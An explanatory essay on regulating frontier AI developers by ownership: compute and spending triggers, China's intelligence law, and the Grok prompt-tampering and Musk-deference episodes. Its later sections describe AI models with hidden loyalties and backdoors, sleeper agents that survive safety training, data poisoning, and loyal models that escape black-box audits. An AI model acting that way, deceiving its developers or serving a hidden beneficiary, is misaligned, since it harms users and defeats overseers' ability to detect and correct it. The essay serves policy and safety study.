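# Regulating AI Developers by Who Owns and Controls Them

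## What an ownership rule is, and what other rules look at

An ownership rule applies to a company based on who owns, finances or controls it, whatever the company makes. Most AI laws instead impose duties based on the model, how it is used, or the size of the company that built it. Ownership rules are older than AI. For example, the United States has long capped foreign voting stakes in its airlines at 25 percent, and it reviews foreign investment in many kinds of technology company.

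Suppose two developers have equally capable language models, each trained with 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, and each developer spends $2 billion a year on AI research. One is a private company in which a rival government holds most of the votes and picks the chairman. The other trades on a domestic stock exchange, and no shareholder owns more than a few per cent of it. Whether the law treats the two alike depends on the trigger, the fact that makes a rule apply.

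Only a rule about owners would treat the two models differently. Among rules about models, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that *Beyond Training* (2026) describes as typical of rules in advanced economies. Both models took thirty times that much. Rules about use apply to both as well. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered in early 2025, would have required a bank to assess the impact of any AI system it used to decide on loans, whichever model it chose. A rule about the developer as an organisation, which lawyers call entity-based regulation, might cover every company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research, and that would include both developers.

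### Why training compute became the usual trigger

Regulators settled on training compute, the computing power used to make a model, for practical reasons. Toner and Fist, summing up workshops that two Washington research centres held on defining frontier AI, noted that a model's ability tends to rise with its training compute, that compute is fairly easy to measure, and that a high threshold spares small companies. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) makes the related argument that while progress came from ever larger pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict text, regulators could see who was scaling up by tracking chips and energy, and could roughly forecast what the next model would do.

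Toner and Fist also warned that new methods might use compute differently, and that a strict rule would give developers a reason to count their compute in ways that keep them under the limit. People in the United States do something similar when they split bank transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, use California's SB 1047 to illustrate how a rule based on training compute can miss a capable model. The bill was aimed at models that took more than 10^26 operations, and over $100 million of compute, to train. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That same month OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.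 Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. OpenAI had published no compute figure, so they relied on a Microsoft paper's estimate that o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters, which they allow may be wrong.

Two changes in method led to the miss. First, developers used to devote about 1 per cent of a model's compute to everything after pretraining, but by mid-2025 industry observers put the share at 10 to 20 per cent, and reinforcement learning was improving ability more per operation than pretraining. The second change is the use of inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering. A reasoning model does better on many tasks when it has longer to think, so a compute figure fixed at the end of training understates what the model can do.

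Lawmakers have fixed part of this. California's later statute, SB 53, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its 10^26 threshold, according to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). But *Beyond Training*, from September 2026, found no existing threshold that accounts for inference.

Training compute is also hard to count. It is unclear whether the total should include the compute used to produce synthetic training data, a failed run that engineers restarted halfway, or learning that continues after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan add the case of a covered model that discovers a design needing less compute, which the developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. These questions can be answered, but two American states could answer them differently and disagree about whether the same model falls under the law. A fixed threshold can also cover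 too much over time, because as compute gets cheaper, models far behind the frontier cross it.

A legislature could instead write a rule that applies when a model has certain dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities, when the public depends on developers to look. They also object to rules based on how a model is used. If a model has learned in training to deceive people, its users can hardly detect this and may be the ones deceived. Use rules can also apply very widely. HB 1709 defined a "decision" so loosely that a small firm advertising a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement.

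### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore propose to regulate the company. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and would consider a test based on compute spending alone or a mix of tests. They argue that companies at the frontier change more slowly than models do, and that generalist legislators can follow a budget more easily than a training method.

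The stronger part of their case is that some risks at a frontier developer do not come from the properties of any model. A company may guard an algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign adversary steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It may hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check. Other risks come from combining models. A capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows a great deal may each be tolerable alone, but less so when one company runs both. A regulator also cannot assume that hundreds of small models working in parallel are safer than one large model because each took less compute to train. And if a developer uses a misaligned model to train the next one or to monitor the company's security, the damage extends well beyond the model that a test would have examined.

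Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier AI to banking rather than to drugs. A pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory because of what its maker does next, so regulators approve drugs one at a time. A safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank. Under a similar regime, an AI company might regularly report on new abilities and dangerous tendencies across everything it trains, stores or runs, and nobody would need to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be, from disclosure to something like nuclear inspection.

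They respond to two objections. The first is that a developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. They reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier the manoeuvre would be obvious. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier. They concede that entity-based rules would not be enough in that case, and that they have no very good answer for the rest of the field.

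A month earlier, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) had been more skeptical of this kind of trigger in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written for the state's governor. They warned against generic developer-level thresholds such as head count, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small firm can build an influential model, and a large firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. They would keep compute as an easy first filter and look harder at whatever it catches. A trigger based on AI spending avoids the problem with large firms in other industries because it ignores the rest of their business, but it can still miss a small firm that builds an influential model. If the budget of the state-controlled developer in the opening example were cut to $200 million, Ball and Ramakrishnan's regime would no longer cover it, though its owner would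 be the same.

Legislators have since combined the two approaches. SB 53 puts its main duties on developers that have passed the compute line and whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million a year. New York originally planned to count what a developer spent on compute, and changed to the same $500 million revenue test in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, comes closest to the Carnegie proposal. It keeps the compute line and adds two tiers, both measured over 36 months:

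| Tier in the FRONTIER Act | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | over $50 million | at least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion |

The bill would displace the California and New York statutes on the matters it covers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The bill is not law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

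### The step to the owner

All these triggers measure a developer's size, spending or compute use, and the duties that follow concern its conduct. Ownership matters only when adding up the totals. SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, so a small laboratory in a large group can't escape the rule because its own revenue is low. It makes no difference whether the group is domestic or foreign, or what business it is in. Ball and Ramakrishnan use common control in the same way. Their paper treats the foreign adversary as someone who might steal from the developer, and gives the developer a duty to prevent the theft. An ownership rule addresses an adversary who appoints the developer's board and so doesn't need to steal.

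An ownership rule needs a different justification from entity-based regulation. Entity-based regulation assumes that any frontier developer can make a dangerous mistake, so it requires all of them to take precautions. An ownership rule assumes that some owners have aims the regulating state has reason to fear, and that ownership lets them pursue those aims through the company. Both assumptions about owners need evidence, and a company's size is not evidence for either.

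Bommasani and colleagues suggest judging a trigger by how early anyone can determine it, how easily they can measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it. Ownership can be determined early, since a company has owners before it has a model. But it is hard to verify, because the registered holder of a share may be a fund or a shell company acting for a beneficial owner, the person who ultimately benefits from or controls the holding.

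From 1 January 2027, New York requires every large frontier developer to file a statement disclosing its owners, under a section of state law set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 per cent or more of it, or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer need name only holders of 50 per cent or more, so a foreign state fund with a 30 per cent stake would not appear. The section places no restrictions on the owners disclosed. A developer that fails to file, or leaves false information uncorrected, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

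### Shares, votes and boards

An owner acts on a company through a short chain of people. Shareholders elect the board of directors, which hires and dismisses the officers, such as the chief executive, and approves the largest decisions. The officers run the business, including which models the company trains and when it releases them. Even a large shareholder ordinarily has no right to give an engineer an order. But everyone in the chain knows that a majority shareholder can replace the directors, who can replace the chief executive.

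A share usually carries a vote and economic rights, which are a claim on profits and on the proceeds of a sale. Companies can separate the two by issuing several classes of share. Suppose a founder holds ten of a company's 100 shares, and those ten carry ten votes each while the other ninety carry one each. The founder casts 100 of the 190 votes, about 53 per cent, but has a claim on only a tenth of the profits. With ten votes a share, the founder needs just over one eleventh of the equity for a majority. An investor may also put in billions for shares with no vote. A percentage of ownership therefore means little without the class of share. Investors also negotiate contracts that give them a board seat or a veto over a sale or a new share issue, and there are several competing legal answers to whether such rights amount to control.

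Directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. In a public benefit corporation, a for-profit form available in many American states, they must also consider a public purpose written into the company's charter and the interests of people its conduct affects. This gives directors legal cover to turn down profit for the sake of safety, but it is weaker as a constraint, because in Delaware, where many American technology companies incorporate, only shareholders can sue over how directors balanced these interests. The form also doesn't restrict who holds the votes, so a single person can control a public benefit corporation.

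### Five risks

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The dangers relevant to who should control a developer include more than misaligned systems, and they differ in who, if anyone, means harm.

Misalignment can arise without anyone intending harm, when training goes wrong in a way nobody notices and the model pursues aims its developer did not intend. SB 53 describes two forms it might take: a model that evades the control of its developer or user, and a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring.

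A hidden loyalty is a concealed disposition to serve a particular person, company or state, which someone with access to training deliberately gives a model. For example, the model might write sound code for every customer except one foreign ministry, and leave a flaw in that ministry's software. The person responsible may install the loyalty as a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, so the model otherwise looks normal.

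In misuse, the model may work as its developer intended, and the harm comes from the person using it. The standard example, which appears in both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, is a model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

The theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, is a security failure. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. SB 53 counts a theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, while the FRONTIER Act would count it even if no one is hurt.

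Finally, the people who control a capable model might use it to seize power, or to keep power they would otherwise lose. A coup or a large fraud on the public has usually needed many helpers, any of whom could refuse or expose the plan. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* explains why AI could make those helpers unnecessary. One system might eventually do the work of whole bureaucracies, act in unison, and hide the evidence so well that nobody could hold the people it acts for to account. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act lists this danger among its catastrophic risks, and both exclude the lawful activity of the federal government.

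## How an owner's wishes can reach a model

Someone has to build an owner's wishes into a model before it can carry a hidden loyalty or help its controllers seize power. Shareholders rarely do this themselves. Their wishes pass through directors, managers, engineers, officials or contracts, and any of the people involved may refuse, leak the plan or make a mistake. How much an owner's identity reveals about a model depends on which of these routes the owner can use and how many people have to cooperate.

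### From a vote to a training run

Shareholders can influence a model through the directors and the chief executive. The most important decisions that shape a model concern five things. The training data are the text a model learns from, together with sample answers that paid raters write or score. A behaviour specification is a written account of how the model should act, which the developer uses to train and grade it. A system prompt is the standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation, and an engineer can edit it in minutes without retraining the model. The safety budget covers the people, computing power and time that go into testing. The release date limits how long the tests can run.

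| Decision | Who must cooperate | Who would notice | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data staff, raters and the engineers who run the training | Colleagues who inspect the data; outsiders only through the model's answers | The slant may not take, or may spread to subjects where it is obvious |
| Behaviour specification | The staff who write it and those who train the model on it | Anyone, if the developer publishes it | A secret clause needs a second version, which many employees must read |
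| System prompt | As few as one engineer with access | Users, sometimes within hours | Users can often get the model to repeat the text |
| Safety budget | The chief executive and senior managers | Safety staff, who may resign or sue | It removes checks but does not aim the model at anything |
| Release date | The chief executive and the product team | Everyone sees the date; few see which tests the developer skipped | Regulators or customers may ask for the results |

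For most shareholders this route is slow and conspicuous. Replacing a board takes a vote, and a new chief executive who wanted a slanted model would still need data staff and engineers to build it. The route is much shorter when the controlling owner also runs the company, because decisions about what a model learns from need no shareholder vote. In August 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and its AI business, told SpaceX employees that Grok, the group's chatbot, would learn from internal company data, including their own work, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026).

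An owner can easily have a system prompt changed, but the change is also easy to detect. Slanting a model through training takes more people, but it leaves no text for a user to read, and researchers have had mixed success in finding behaviour that someone implanted on purpose. An owner can also make misalignment more likely without meaning any harm, by cutting the safety budget to get a model sooner and accepting whatever faults training happened to produce.

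### Lenders and suppliers

Frontier developers need large amounts of computing power, and the companies that sell it often finance them too. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026, seven technology companies bought $26 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the public one. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, notes that five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, and that their new shares carry no vote on general matters.

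The suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not. Broadcom supplies computing equipment and offers financing to help Anthropic pay the rent. The chip maker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock in stages, as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. Google had promised a further $20 billion, subject to conditions. Such terms decide when Anthropic can draw money and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner adds that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

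A supplier that did want to use them would need its own executives to make the threat and the developer's chief executive to give in. Lawyers on both sides would know the contract, and a listed company has to disclose the important ones, but a threat made by telephone would not appear in any filing. The threat would fail if the developer had cash or another supplier. Anthropic had about $70.7 billion of commitments falling due in the twelve months after September 2026, and expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Part of that money came from Google and AMD. Their purchases turned $12.5 billion of conditional financing into cash without those conditions, which reduced the two suppliers' hold over the company.

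Withholding chips is also an imprecise way to influence a model. It can delay the model or push a developer towards particular hardware, but a supplier that wanted the model to recommend its products would have to ask for that, and the developer's engineers would have to make the change.

### Taking the model itself

Some owners might bypass the managers and get direct access to the weights or the technical secrets behind them. A parent company may run the whole group's computer systems, lend its engineers to the developer, or hold a contractual right to inspect research. An owner who can only copy the weights might misuse the copy, but this wouldn't change the model the developer's customers use. To plant a backdoor in that model, the owner must be able to change the developer's files or training runs.

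To copy a model's weights, the parent needs a system administrator to help or someone in the group's security team to ignore it. Access logs would record the copying, but the parent may also employ the people who read them. The developer can prevent this by giving access only to staff who need it, whatever their rank, and by requiring engineers from the parent to get approval from someone the parent cannot dismiss. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so copying them is not a concern, but the parent could still have altered them before release.

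### Orders from the owner's own government

An owner may also act because a state requires it to. In debates about Chinese developers, people usually cite the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), slightly amended in 2018. Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with law, and to protect any secrets they learn about that work. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for the help they need. Articles 16 and 17 let their officers enter restricted places, question people, examine files, and use or requisition communications equipment and buildings. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs them faces dismissal, up to fifteen days' detention or prosecution.

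The law also sets limits. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and lawful interests, Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or disclose trade secrets, and Article 27 gives people a right to complain and prohibits retaliation. None of the articles mentions altering a product. Whether an agency could demand a backdoor in a language model as "necessary support" depends on what counts as intelligence work, which the law does not define.

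Scholars disagree about whether Article 7 demands active help. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, reads the new law as obliging organisations to help the state collect intelligence. The Counterespionage Law of 2014 required them to prevent and stop spying against China, and he describes the change as a move from defence to offence. He points out that the new law does not distinguish obstruction from a mere failure to help, grants no express right to refuse, and provides no way to suspend an improper demand. American companies, by contrast, have often challenged intelligence requests in federal court.

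Gu Bin, of Beijing Foreign Studies University, replied to such readings that Article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive spying and that intelligence work must be defensive. Jeremy Daum, writing for China Law Translate in 2024, doubted that the drafters meant to require people to gather information. He noted that the law punishes only obstruction, that the phrase "in accordance with law" brings in other statutes such as the one protecting personal information, and that Article 11 describes the intelligence the agencies collect as concerning foreign-linked acts that harm China's security or interests. But he accepted that a company would struggle to refuse a direct request from the security services.

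They also dispute how far the law reaches abroad. In 2018 the telecoms company Huawei submitted an opinion from the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun that Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China were outside the law's jurisdiction. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* questioned the firm's independence, noting that its managing partner was also its deputy Party secretary. It added that Huawei material presented a review by the law firm Clifford Chance as an independent legal opinion, although the review contained an explicit disclaimer that it was not an opinion on Chinese law.

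Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a Swedish policy brief, argues that a company's nationality usually follows the seat of its parent, so nothing in China's intelligence law prevents it from covering a whole Chinese corporate group. By the same reasoning, the law covers a foreign company's branch in China but not the foreign parent. A Chinese parent could instruct its subsidiaries abroad to cooperate, and could make this easier by replacing their managers with Chinese citizens, who are personally bound by the law. Tanner and Carlsson interpret one change to the law's text in opposite ways. A draft of May 2017 listed enterprises among those who must help, while the final text mentions only "organisations". Tanner counts this as one of several softenings, though he doubts that it gives companies much relief. Carlsson thinks the legislators chose the broad word so that no kind of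 organisation could escape the obligation.

The wording of the law may matter less than either side assumes. Carlsson argues that Chinese citizens and companies find it hard to resist the authorities because of power relations and custom that predate the law. The authorities can also put pressure on people abroad, whatever passport they hold, through any relatives or property they have in China. Australia avoided having to interpret the law when it kept Huawei out of its 5G networks in 2018. According to The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws*, the government's test was whether a vendor was likely to receive "extrajudicial directions" from a foreign government that conflict with Australian law. Huawei replied that Chinese law gives the government no authority to make telecoms firms install backdoors.

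An order to alter a model would need officials who want the change, managers who pass it on and engineers skilled enough to make it. Outsiders would have little chance of learning about it. Cory (2026) told a United States congressional commission on China that no independent court can review the Chinese state's access to data and that no transparency rule would reveal when access occurs. The order might still fail for technical reasons, or because an engineer who had left the country described it. A developer with foreign customers also has a strong commercial reason to delay. Tanner and Carlsson describe powers and pressures, but neither cites a case in which officials ordered a company to change how a model behaves.

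A state's power to compel people does not always depend on who owns their employer, either. The American counterintelligence centre warned that China's security laws may compel Chinese nationals working in China for American firms to assist its intelligence services (NCSC, 2023). A rule based only on who owns those firms would miss this risk.

### Pressure without an order

Owners also influence a company informally. A message to an engineer, a complaint in a meeting or a well-known opinion may be enough to get one employee who wants to please the owner to change the model. If changes need a second person's approval, colleagues would notice the attempt, and the second person could stop it if they are free to say no. Nobody has to record a reason, so an investigator who finds the change may never learn whether the owner asked for it. The best-documented example is Grok, the chatbot of xAI,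 the company Musk founded and owned. Grok also answers users publicly on his social network X.

In February 2025 Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had changed the prompt without approval (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

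On 14 May Grok began answering unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide* quotes xAI's explanation that at about 3:15 that morning somebody made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the bot that replies on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten the review of changes and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that the prompts were published on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

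xAI did not name the person responsible. Nor did it disclose what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had earlier accused the country's leaders of openly pushing for the genocide of white people, and SpaceDaily reported that Grok told one user its creators at xAI had instructed it to raise the subject. That answer fits xAI's admission that the prompt contained an instruction, but a chatbot has no reliable knowledge of who wrote its prompt or why. Musk might have asked for the change, an employee might have guessed that he would like it, or an employee might have wanted to embarrass him. xAI's statement gives no means of choosing between these explanations.

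In July 2025, Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", and on 8 July xAI removed a directive from its system prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison believed the directive was a line telling the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that such models do not precisely understand their prompts, and that the changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic material. If so, one sentence had effects well beyond its wording, and an owner could not reliably steer a model this way.

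The same week, xAI released Grok 4, and users found that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and asked for a one-word answer. Its visible reasoning showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, then answered "Israel". The data scientist Jeremy Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations Grok gave him on the same topic were about Musk, according to *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion before answering tough questions*. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reported that others saw the same pattern with abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not when they asked for the best type of mango.

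Willison then looked for an instruction that might explain this. Grok readily repeated its system prompt and a description of its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. The prompt told it to find sources representing all sides of a controversial question. The behaviour also varied. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, it ran several searches and returned a long comparison. For another user, Grok looked up its own past statements and answered "Palestine". Willison's best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so looked for Musk's views when asked for its own. He thought this was probably unintended.

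xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It said that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then looked for what xAI or Musk had said so as to align itself with the company. The company added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis, and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. If that account is right, the owner's views shaped some answers although nobody had ordered it and no employee had cooperated. Nobody outside xAI could tell whether its training had rewarded deference to Musk, by design or by accident, because the prompt and the visible reasoning do not reveal what happened in training. Users caught the behaviour within days because the searches were on display. A model that had absorbed the same deference without needing to search would have been much harder to catch.

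### The accusations of 2026

Former employees have since described the owner as more directly involved in decisions about sexual content. Early in 2026 The Washington Post reported, citing documents and half a dozen former employees, that xAI had loosened Grok's restrictions on sexual material to attract users. Knobloch writes in *Media report* that in spring 2025 the company had asked the team shaping Grok's answers to sign a waiver about working with such content. According to The Independent, insiders traced the policy to Musk and alleged that the company had ignored staff warnings. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, said in The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that he often showed her messages to xAI engineers telling them to make Grok "more 'based'", internet slang for being unapologetic about one's opinions. She was in a custody dispute with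 him at the time, which is a reason for caution about her account.

In June a former engineer, Devin Kim, sued xAI and its parent SpaceX, alleging that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns. According to a Ukrainian report, *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026), Kim had warned that Grok might encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction, and he had worked on reassessing Grok's political bias after the "MechaHitler" episode. On 1 December New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. Its 83-page complaint alleges that Grok made sexual images of real people, including children who live in the state, according to *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (MadRobot, 2026). *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the complaint also alleges that employees,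 testers and users repeatedly warned xAI and Musk, and that management dismissed or ignored the warnings.

These are allegations from two recent suits. If they are true, the owner influenced Grok through training and weakened safeguards, for commercial reasons. Users could see the images as soon as Grok produced them, but the account of who had loosened the safeguards, and why, became public months after the waiver, through people who had left.

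### Reach, motive and concealment

An owner's identity is evidence about a model when the owner can influence the decisions that would slant it, has a motive to slant it, and could do so without outsiders finding out. All three conditions must hold. As a rough illustration, suppose an owner can certainly change how a model is trained, has a one in ten chance of wanting to slant it on a given subject, and would escape notice one time in five. The chance of an undetected slant on that subject is 1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent. If the owner cannot influence training, the chance is zero, however strong the motive. The third condition matters because a buyer or regulator who could detect a slant by examining the model would not need to infer it from who owns the developer.

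A passive pension fund that holds 3 per cent of a listed developer has almost no influence over the developer's models. It votes on directors, usually alongside thousands of other holders, and doesn't talk to engineers. It wants returns, and it probably owns shares in the developer's competitors too. Such investors may collectively push a company to release models sooner, but nearly every shareholder adds to that pressure, so a regulator learns nothing new about the model from the fund's name.

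A supplier with financing rights can influence some decisions, chiefly how much computing power the developer gets and when. It has an obvious motive to sell more chips, and if it also builds models, it may want a competitor's to arrive late. It could threaten the developer privately without anyone else finding out. Its stake is therefore some evidence that it influenced delays and choices of hardware, but only weak evidence that it influenced what the model tells users, because it would have to win over the developer's staff, who have little to gain and could expose the attempt.

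A controlling founder who runs the company has the most direct reach. Whether that founder's wishes shape the model then depends on motive and concealment, which both vary by subject. Musk's ownership was a good reason to check Grok's answers about Musk, but almost no reason to doubt its arithmetic. Concealment also depends on the method. Thousands of users will probably spot a crude prompt change, but a slant in the training data may last for months, especially if employees who object lose their jobs.

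State-directed parents come closest to meeting all three conditions. They can appoint the developer's managers, and the state can add legal or informal pressure. The motive may be espionage, propaganda or sabotage. A duty of secrecy and the absence of independent courts make concealment easier than it would be for a founder in an open society. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party go further in a November 2026 report. They argue that a company that adopts a model also takes in the influence of those who trained it, that Chinese developers increasingly answer to Beijing, and that leading ones depend on state investment funds and state-owned shareholders.

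Meeting the test makes it more likely that a developer's model is slanted, but does not prove it. State money shows that officials could influence a developer. Showing that they gave an order, or that the model behaves in a slanted way, would take separate evidence. The test also does not require the state to hold shares. If Carlsson is right that the pressure comes from the state's power over people and property, a privately owned developer in the same country would score nearly as high on reach and concealment as one with state shareholders.

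## Whether testing can replace knowing who owns the developer

If buyers could find everything a developer had put into a model by testing it, they would have little need to ask about the owner's reach, motive and chances of concealment. But if testing misses what a developer set out to hide, ownership is one of the few remaining clues that something may be hidden.

How far an audit can settle whether a model has a hidden loyalty depends on how often it detects one. Suppose a buyer who knows only who owns the developer puts the chance of a hidden loyalty at 2 per cent. The model then passes an audit that would catch such a loyalty 95 times in 100 and never raises a false alarm. The chance falls to (0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98), or about 0.1 per cent, and the owner hardly matters. If the audit would catch only 10 in 100, the chance falls only to 1.8 per cent, so passing it barely changes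 the buyer's estimate.

### Why hidden behaviour is hard to find

Testers find most faults by running a model on many inputs and reading the outputs. A backdoor defeats this method because the tester doesn't know the trigger. Even a four-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^16 possibilities, and a tester who tried a million a second would need about 300 years to try them all. A hidden loyalty can be even harder to find because it may respond to a kind of person or situation rather than fixed words, and the harm may look like an ordinary mistake.

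People also cannot read a model the way a programmer reads software. In a conventional program, a reviewer can point to the line of code that treats one customer worse than others. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and no single number holds such a rule. Researchers have tools that give a partial view inside a model. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to recognise a pattern in the model's internal activity, and a sparse autoencoder splits that activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. Both tools require the weights, so outsiders can use them on a Chinese developer's open-weight model, but not on a closed American one unless its developer gives them access.

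### Experiments with planted behaviour

Researchers test audits by building a model with a hidden behaviour and checking whether the audit finds it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reviews the earlier work. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents", language models with backdoors, and found that the backdoors could survive safety training. Adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it, could hide a backdoor without removing it. MacDiarmid and colleagues later detected these sleeper agents with simple probes. It is still unknown whether probes would work on a model whose maker had trained it to evade them.

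In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran a blind audit in which one team trained models with hidden objectives, and other teams with different amounts of access tried to find the objectives. Teams that could use sparse autoencoders recovered hidden objectives. Asking the model directly under realistic conditions never worked.

In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data were enough to create a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Carlini and colleagues had already shown that tampering with the web datasets used in training was practical at modest cost. An outsider who can do this needs no shares, board seat or job at the developer, so knowing who owns the developer does not protect against this.

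Lamerton and Roger went on to test a loyalty to a particular person, which nobody had done before. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to encourage users towards extreme acts, such as political violence or sabotage, that would benefit one politician. The models were meant to do this only with users who already held extreme views that favoured the politician. With such users, they gave the harmful encouragement about 70 per cent of the time. They did so in at most one in 40 conversations with users without such views, and in at most one in 100 when a different politician stood to gain. In ordinary use they were almost indistinguishable from the original models.

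Lamerton and Roger then audited the models through conversation alone, using five techniques that included direct questions and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. Some auditors knew only that the model might have a hidden objective, some that it might be loyal to somebody, and some knew the condition but not the politician. Across these three levels of knowledge, none of the 450 answers from each model revealed the loyalty. Once the auditors knew the politician's name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17 per cent of answers, and the other techniques did so in at most 13 per cent.

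An automated auditing agent called Petri, which holds long conversations with the model under test, did little better. It could not reliably tell the trained models from the originals until it was given both the politician and the condition. Even then, the smallest of the original models produced loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its audits, although nobody had trained it to be loyal. A suspicious answer therefore proves little without a comparison. When Lamerton and Roger asked the 7-billion-parameter model the same questions about the real beneficiary and four other politicians, it showed signs of loyalty in 18 per cent of its answers about the beneficiary and in 4 to 8 per cent of its answers about the others.

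These results suggest that knowing who owns a developer can help auditors even if no owner is banned. An auditor can look for a loyalty by testing each possible beneficiary under each possible condition. With 100 beneficiaries, 1,000 conditions and 20 audits for each pair, that takes two million audits. If knowing the owner cuts the beneficiaries to three, it takes 60,000. The narrower search works only if the loyalty serves the owner or someone close to the owner. It would miss a loyalty planted by an employee working for a foreign intelligence service or by an outsider who poisoned the data.

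The most effective method was to read the training data. Lamerton and Roger had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how worrying 100 random conversations from each training set were. When one conversation in eight was harmful, five of the seven rated most worrying came from the harmful set. When only one in 32 was harmful, one of three did. These counts are tiny, though a single flagged conversation would be enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might craft data that passes such a check. The check also requires access to the training data, which developers seldom release even when they release a model's weights. A regulator with a legal right to inspect training data would depend less on knowing the owner than one who could only question the finished model.

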